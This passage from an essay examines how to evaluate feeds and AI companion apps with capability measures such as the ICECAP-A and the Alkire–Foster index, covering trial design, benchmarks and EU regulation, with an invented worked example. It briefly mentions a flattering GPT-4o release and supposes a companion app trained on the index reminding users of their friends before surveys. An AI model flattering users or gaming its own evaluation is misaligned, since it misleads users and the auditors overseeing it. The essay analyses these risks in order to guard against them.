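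This improves on star ratings. But for the widower, the difficulty of reaching the choir without a car might count 20 points against it, so the recommender would correctly suggest the television every night. Its score would not show that his options were poor.

Supporters of preferences could reply by asking the widower what he would want if there were a late bus. Many philosophers define welfare by the preferences a person would have if she were well informed and free from pressure, which excludes many adapted preferences. But someone has to decide which conditions he should imagine. Including a late bus but not a chauffeur requires a judgement about what opportunities a person ought to have, very like the judgements Sen and Nussbaum make.

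Better wellbeing questionnaires also detect more than critics sometimes acknowledge. Zhao and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both asked people about their social lives, without using a theory of capabilities, and found social effects that did not show up in mood scores. No experiment has yet shown that a capability measure detects harm from a feed or a chatbot that a broad wellbeing survey would miss.

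The case for measuring capabilities is therefore strongest for people whom user surveys are in principle least able to assess, such as those who have stopped expecting much. For a healthy student with a phone, a car and plenty of friends, a good questionnaire about mood and relationships is cheaper and may reveal nearly as much. Sen counts happiness among the things that make a life go well, so evaluators can keep the questionnaire and add questions about what people are able to do.

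## Building a capability-based evaluation

Health economists use a short questionnaire, the ICECAP-A, to measure what people are able to do. They developed it because a treatment or care service can change someone's life without changing their health. A wheelchair may do nothing for a woman's illness and still let her visit her sister. A similar questionnaire could supply the data for judging a feed or a companion system. The Alkire–Foster method, used in development economics, turns such data into an index that combines how many people fall short with how many parts of their lives are affected.

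### Five questions and a score

The ICECAP-A is based on interviews with 36 members of the public about what mattered in their lives. It covers stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement (achieving and progressing) and enjoyment. Each question has four possible answers, from level 1 (no capability) to level 4 (full capability). The answers begin "I am able to" or "I can have", so a man who prefers to live alone can still report that he could have plenty of company.

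In *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) showed 413 British adults a series of 16 imaginary lives to find out how much each answer should count. One life might combine a high level of achievement with very little friendship. People picked the best and worst feature of each life, and the researchers estimated the value of each answer from how often people picked it.

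| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

A person's score is the sum of five values, one from each row. It ranges from 0 (level 1 in every row) to 1 (level 4 in every row). Suppose the widower who can't get to his choir answers 4 for stability, 2 for attachment and 3 for everything else. He scores 0.222 + 0.096 + 0.156 + 0.159 + 0.154 = 0.787. If the council adds a late bus and he moves up to 3 for attachment and 4 for autonomy, his score rises to 0.912.

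Moving up one level adds more to the score at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Going from level 1 to level 2 on attachment adds 0.120, while going from level 3 to level 4 adds 0.039. An app that gives a little company to a user with no friends therefore gets about three times as much credit as one that gives a little more to a user who already has many friends.

These weights come from the general public, and companion users might choose different ones. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier people put less weight on attachment and more on stability and autonomy. They may have adjusted to having little companionship, or people who value companionship less may end up with less of it. Either way, a firm that re-estimated the weights among its own lonely users would probably give less weight to the loss of a friend.

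### What the questionnaire can detect

People seem to understand that the questions are about opportunity. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* (Kinghorn and Afentou, 2020) cites interviews in which people thought aloud as they answered. Most grasped the idea of capability, and some said they were able to do more than they actually did.

Scores also differ between groups in mostly plausible ways. In a Hungarian survey, *Capability of well-being* found differences by health, income, education and whether people lived with someone, but not by type of settlement. This last finding matters for the widower, whose problem is partly his bus service. The type of place people live in may affect these five capabilities less than expected, or people may get used to its drawbacks.

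Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, tested for this kind of adjustment using answers from over 6,800 people in five countries, some healthy and some with conditions such as arthritis or depression. They checked whether people with the same overall capability answered the individual questions the same way regardless of health, age, sex or education. The answers were similar enough to compare group averages. In an earlier study of patients with skin conditions, the questionnaire failed the same kind of test when patients were grouped by age or marital status.

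The test can detect people who have adjusted to one limitation, such as a man with arthritis who now calls himself independent because he has stopped trying to leave the house. But it misses anyone whose expectations have fallen equally across all five questions, because their answers look like those of a person with more capability. The ICECAP-A therefore reduces the problem of adaptive preferences but doesn't remove it, so an evaluation also needs factual questions, such as when the last bus leaves.

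Another weakness is that many people already score near the top. In the Hungarian survey, adults under 65 averaged 0.89 with an SD of 0.13, and the top answer was the most common for every question except achievement. An effect of 0.1 SD would be 0.013 points. The average would rise by that much if one person in three moved from level 3 to level 4 on attachment, or if one in nine moved from level 1 to level 2.

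Keeley, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2015), in *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, followed people for six months in a trial of exercise for knee pain. Those whose anxiety got worse lost an average of 0.071 points on the ICECAP-A, while those whose anxiety eased gained only 0.020. Their health-related quality of life also fell more than it rose (−0.054 and +0.021). Participants began with an average ICECAP-A score of 0.89, which left little room for improvement. In a trial of a popular app, the ICECAP-A would probably detect harm more easily than benefit.

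Economists have used capability measures cautiously. *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions*, a review, found ten economic evaluations that used a capability measure as a secondary outcome and none that used one as the primary outcome. In a study of diabetic foot ulcers, the health measure fell while the capability measure rose, and in a study of older people the reverse happened. Using a capability measure can therefore change the conclusion about a treatment, although these differences were small and may be due to chance.

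The ICECAP-A also has no question about public life, which an evaluation of a news feed would need. *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)* compares the ICECAP-A with a family of questionnaires based on Nussbaum's list, which cover control over one's environment. An evaluator could add a question about taking part in local decisions, taken from one of these questionnaires.

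### Counting shortfalls

An average score can hide serious losses to a few people. Alkire and Foster's *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009) sets out a method that keeps track of the people at the bottom. They designed it to measure poverty, but *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, which they wrote with colleagues, notes that it suits other subjects too.

The evaluator chooses several dimensions of life and sets a threshold for each. A person below the threshold has a shortfall in that dimension. The evaluator then decides how many shortfalls someone needs before she counts as affected. With $n$ people, $d$ equally weighted dimensions, $q$ affected people and $c_i$ shortfalls for person $i$, the index is

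$$M_0 = H \times A, \qquad H = \frac{q}{n}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\ \text{affected}} \frac{c_i}{d}$$

$H$ is the share of people affected, and $A$ is the average share of dimensions in which they fall short.

Alkire and Foster explain why the second cut-off is necessary. If one shortfall were enough, a long list of dimensions would make almost everybody count as affected, including someone who is happy living alone and has no interest in local politics. Requiring a shortfall in every dimension would exclude a healthy woman with no friends, money or home. The United Nations' best-known poverty index takes a middle course, counting people as poor if their shortfalls carry at least a third of the total weight. *Moderate Multidimensional Poverty Index* describes the index's ten indicators, which cover health, education and living standards.

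Multiplying $H$ by $A$ makes the index respond when someone who is already badly off falls below the threshold in another dimension, which a headcount would miss. The index also works with answers such as "a little" and "quite a lot", because it uses only which side of the threshold an answer falls on. It therefore ignores how far below the threshold a person is.

The choice of which capabilities to measure can decide the result of an evaluation. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" for machine-learning systems that starts from Sen's and Nussbaum's work and selects the capabilities relevant to a system's purpose. Selecting by purpose makes sense for software that reads eye scans, but for a video feed whose stated purpose is entertainment, it could leave out friendship and civic life, where unintended effects are likely.

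*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes that the people a system affects should decide which capabilities count. Developers would work with them throughout a project and pay particular attention to those with the least power. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that companies usually involve users only to evaluate what designers have already built, and mostly by watching what they do. For a companion app, the people choosing the capabilities should include some who don't use it but have a friend or parent who does.

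### A companion app before and after a redesign

Suppose such a panel chooses four dimensions for a companion app and gives them equal weight. The panel, the app and all the data here are invented.

| Dimension | A user has a shortfall if she… |
|---|---|
| Company | couldn't arrange to see a friend or relative within a week |
| Help | has nobody who would drive her to hospital at night |
| Local life | can't get to any local group or meeting that interests her |
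| Control | regularly fails to stop chatting when she means to |

A person counts as affected if she has at least two shortfalls. The company then redesigns the app to remember more about each user and to start conversations itself. Ten users answer the questions just before the change and again a year later.

| User | Stars before → after | Shortfalls before | Shortfalls after |
|---|---|---|---|
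| 1 to 4 (each) | 4 → 5 | None | None |
| 5 | 4 → 4 | Local life | None |
| 6 | 3 → 4 | Company | Company, help |
| 7 | 4 → 4 | Local life | Local life |
| 8 | 3 → 4 | Company, local life | Company, help, local life |
| 9 | 3 → 4 | Company, help | Company, help, control |
| 10 | 3 → 3 | Help, local life | Help, local life |

Mean satisfaction goes up from 3.6 to 4.3 stars, and nobody gives a lower rating than before. But the number of affected users rises from three to four, and they fall short in more dimensions:

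$$\text{before: } \frac{3}{10} \times \frac{2+2+2}{3 \times 4} = 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.15$$

$$\text{after: } \frac{4}{10} \times \frac{2+3+3+2}{4 \times 4} = 0.40 \times 0.625 = 0.25$$

The index can be read as the number of counted shortfalls divided by 40, the maximum that ten users could have. It leaves out user 7's single shortfall, and user 5's recovery doesn't improve it, because neither user was affected to begin with.

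An evaluator should check whether the result depends on the cut-off. If one shortfall is enough to count a person as affected, the share of people affected falls from 60% to 50%, but the index still worsens from 0.225 to 0.275. If three are required, the index worsens from zero to 0.15. The redesign looks worse at each of these cut-offs, so the panel needn't agree on which to use.

The index also breaks down by dimension. Among affected users, shortfalls in help doubled from two to four, shortfalls in company and control each rose by one, and shortfalls in local life stayed the same. The developer might check whether conversations started by the app, a new feature, have replaced calls to the people who used to offer lifts. Users 6, 8 and 9 each rated the app one star higher even though they became worse off, so the star ratings would not have prompted that check.

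### Designing the trial

Comparing the same users before and after the redesign can't show that the redesign caused any change. Users 6 and 8 might have lost the neighbour with the car whichever version they had. To isolate the redesign's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the old or new version when they sign up, before habits form. A third group could get another pleasant daily activity instead of the companion, to reveal any harm that both versions cause.

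Keeping that third group away from companions for a year would be difficult. If a third of its members downloaded a rival app and used it just as much, the measured effect of having a companion would shrink by about a third. Researchers would need to ask participants about other apps and, with their permission, check their phones.

If 63% dropped out, as in the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, researchers would have to recruit about 4,300 people per group to end up with the 1,600 needed to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Threshold measures require even larger samples because they discard detail. Each group would need about 2,100 people at the end for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share affected from 30% to 34%.

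Participants could answer the ICECAP-A and the shortfall questions at the start and after three, six and twelve months. Each time, they could also keep a diary for one week, noting whom they met or phoned and who had helped whom. Researchers could ask about specific civic activities, such as going to a residents' meeting or writing to a councillor, because a question about being "politically active" would be easier to answer carelessly. They could confirm some of the answers from attendance lists.

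Each participant could name three friends to report on her at the start, before anyone knows which version she will get. Asking those friends to fill in the ICECAP-A on her behalf may be unreliable, because Kinghorn and Afentou found that such answers vary widely. They had 61 members of the public score the same invented person with dementia. The average score was 0.43 with an SD of 0.16, so if the scores were roughly normal, about a third of them fell below 0.27 or above 0.59. Some people imagined how the person would feel, and others judged the facts of the case.

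Friends are better placed to report on their own lives. They can say how often they saw the participant last month, whether they could count on her for help, and how lonely they are. Asking them this would record losses to people who never opened the app. It would still miss acquaintances, because nobody names them, and they may be the first to lose touch.

Randomly assigning individuals fails when a system's effects spread to people who weren't assigned to it. If a new feed makes some residents angrier at a planning meeting, the meeting is also worse for residents with a different feed, so comparing the two groups understates the effect. Researchers can instead assign whole towns. To measure the spread directly, they could give the new feed to 80% of users in some towns, 20% in others and none in the rest. They could then compare users who kept the old feed across the three sets of towns,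 and do the same for people who use no feed.

This costs a great deal of precision, because people in the same town resemble each other. If researchers survey $m$ people per town and $\rho$ is the correlation between two people from the same town, the sample has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 50 people per town and $\rho$ at 0.02, the factor is 1.98. Detecting 0.1 SD then takes about 3,200 people in 64 towns per group. Surveying 200 people per town would still require 40 towns per group, and about 8,000 interviews.

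Measuring effects across whole towns works for a social network that most residents use, but poorly for a companion app with few users. If 3% of a town uses the app and each user has three close friends, at most 9% of residents are friends of a user. An effect of 0.2 SD on every one of those friends would move the town's average by only 0.018 SD, far too little to detect. Data from friends whom users name are therefore better for evaluating companion apps.

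### What people could have done

Diaries don't record opportunities that people didn't take. *Evolution of Multidimensional Poverty in Crisis-Ridden Mozambique* notes that most available data describe functionings but, drawing on Alkire's work, defends using such data to learn something about capabilities. Anyone who saw a friend last week was able to, so data on functionings give a minimum for the number of people with that capability. Suppose that, of 100 users, 60 saw a friend, 25 say they didn't want to and 15 say they wanted to but couldn't. Then at least 60 were able to see a friend, and 85 were if all the answers are accurate.

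Researchers can narrow the range by offering a random half of those 25 people an opportunity, such as a free taxi to a club of their choice. If ten of the 12 who get the offer go, while hardly anyone in the other half does, a lack of transport had probably kept many of them from going, whatever their survey answers. If none go, the result is harder to interpret, because some may have lost the confidence to walk into a room of strangers.

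The other difficulty is that a company may change its app every few weeks, so a one-year trial of a particular version would produce results for a version that no longer exists. Researchers could instead test a lasting feature, such as the companion's ability to start conversations, and keep it switched off for a small random group through all other updates. On an app with five million users, 1% would be 50,000 people, more than enough even if most never answered a survey.

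### Scoring replies instead of lives

Automated tests are a much cheaper alternative for developers. HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in 2025, gives chatbots hundreds of scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Other language models then score the replies against principles such as respecting users' attention and supporting their relationships. The benchmark also repeats the scenarios after telling the chatbot to disregard users' wellbeing. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, from the technology company Gloo, scores answers in seven areas of life, including relationships, finances, meaning and faith.

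A team can run a benchmark overnight and stop a bad version before anyone uses it. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A benchmark is better than a trial for catching plainly bad advice, such as encouraging a teenager to skip meals, because researchers shouldn't wait a year to find out whether that advice does harm.

But the benchmark scores only the companion's reply. Suppose a user writes that he has been talking to his companion instead of calling his brother. The reply "Why not call him tonight?" earns full marks. If the app then sends him a notification at eight, when he was about to pick up the phone, the score doesn't change. The same reply might also help one user and annoy another who has already called his brother twice.

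The Flourishing AI Benchmark combines its seven scores using a geometric mean (the seventh root of their product), so a low score in one area reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. A model with 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh would get about 77 instead of 81. This penalty is mild, so a high total can still conceal the failure. Listing the areas below a threshold, as in the Alkire–Foster method, would expose it.

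Finding out whether a higher benchmark score means better lives requires comparing scores with how people fare. Researchers could score several versions of a chatbot, assign people to them at random and check after a year whether those given higher-scoring versions are doing better. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendly and distant chatbots had nearly the same effect on emotional health after four weeks, so a benchmark that gave them very different scores would not have predicted that outcome.

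### Audits and training

One expert whom Jenkins and Nericcio interviewed suggested that if moral concerns could be measured reliably, engineers could include those measures in the function that a model optimises. Jenkins and Nericcio also want metrics that developers can use to tune their systems. Optimising for a capability index would be a natural next step for a company that has one. There is a case for doing so, because if an annual audit never affects training, the system is still optimised for engagement for the rest of the year.

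The app can influence the answers used to calculate the index. A companion trained to raise it might learn to remind users how many friends they have shortly before a survey. Thresholds also give the company an incentive to focus on the users who are easiest to move out of the count. In the example, it could improve its index most easily by finding a local group for user 10, who needs to lose only one shortfall to drop out of the count, and ignoring users 8 and 9, who would each need to lose two. The poverty measure creates the same incentive, but governments rarely have software that can find the people just below the line and target them individually.

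Choosing the best-scoring version also produces false improvements without any manipulation. Suppose a company tries 20 versions on 800 people each and keeps the one with the best capability score. If all 20 are equally effective, the winner will still score about 0.07 SD above average by chance, which is roughly the size of the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook. A new trial of the winner would reveal this.

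Reserving the index for audits is safer than training on it. Engineers could train systems on immediate behaviour, such as ending a conversation when the user says goodnight, and outside researchers could use the index every year to check whether users' lives had changed. The researchers would choose the sample, vary the questions and withhold the raw answers from the company. Friends' reports and attendance lists would help, since an app has less influence over them than over users' own answers.

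Companies will still optimise for an audit that carries large fines, and if the auditors publish their four thresholds, companies will study them. Keeping part of the questionnaire secret makes this harder, but it also stops users from seeing and disputing the standard, which was the reason for involving them in the choice. A reasonable compromise is to publish the dimensions but withhold the exact questions until the audit is over.

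### Who could require it

Companies have little reason to pay for a year-long trial that might embarrass them. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators some leverage by requiring online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks from their services, including their recommender systems, every year. The risks they must assess include harm to civic discourse and serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must also reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

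The law already covers effects on civic discourse, which is shared, so it includes effects that no user would report in a satisfaction survey. But it does not prescribe a measure, and a company can choose its own method as long as the regulator finds the assessment adequate.

The European Commission has begun to test what counts as adequate risk assessment and mitigation. On 10 July 2026 it preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook breached the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). In the Commission's view, Meta had failed to consider some of these features when it assessed the risks to users' wellbeing (SCL, *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive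 design breaches DSA*, 2026), and its efforts to reduce the risks were inadequate (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). The Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, 2026).

These findings impose no penalty. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* (2026) explains that Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision in the investigation, which began in May 2024. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis contestable and the announcement partly symbolic.

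According to Verfassungsblog, the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". That leaves open what the recommender should optimise for instead. Meta could satisfy the request by replacing predicted clicks with predicted survey answers, without anyone learning whether users saw more of their friends or took a greater part in local life. The Commission could instead ask for evidence from a trial. For example, Meta could first turn off infinite scroll in randomly chosen towns and let outside researchers survey residents, with and without accounts, before and after the change.

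The Act does less about companion systems. An app with two million European users is far below the size threshold, and offering private conversations with a chatbot may not make a service an online platform, because the Act reserves that term for services that spread users' content to the public. Public buyers could fill part of this gap. A council that buys companion systems for isolated pensioners could require, as a condition of the contract, a trial that uses the ICECAP-A and includes the relatives and neighbours who used to visit them.
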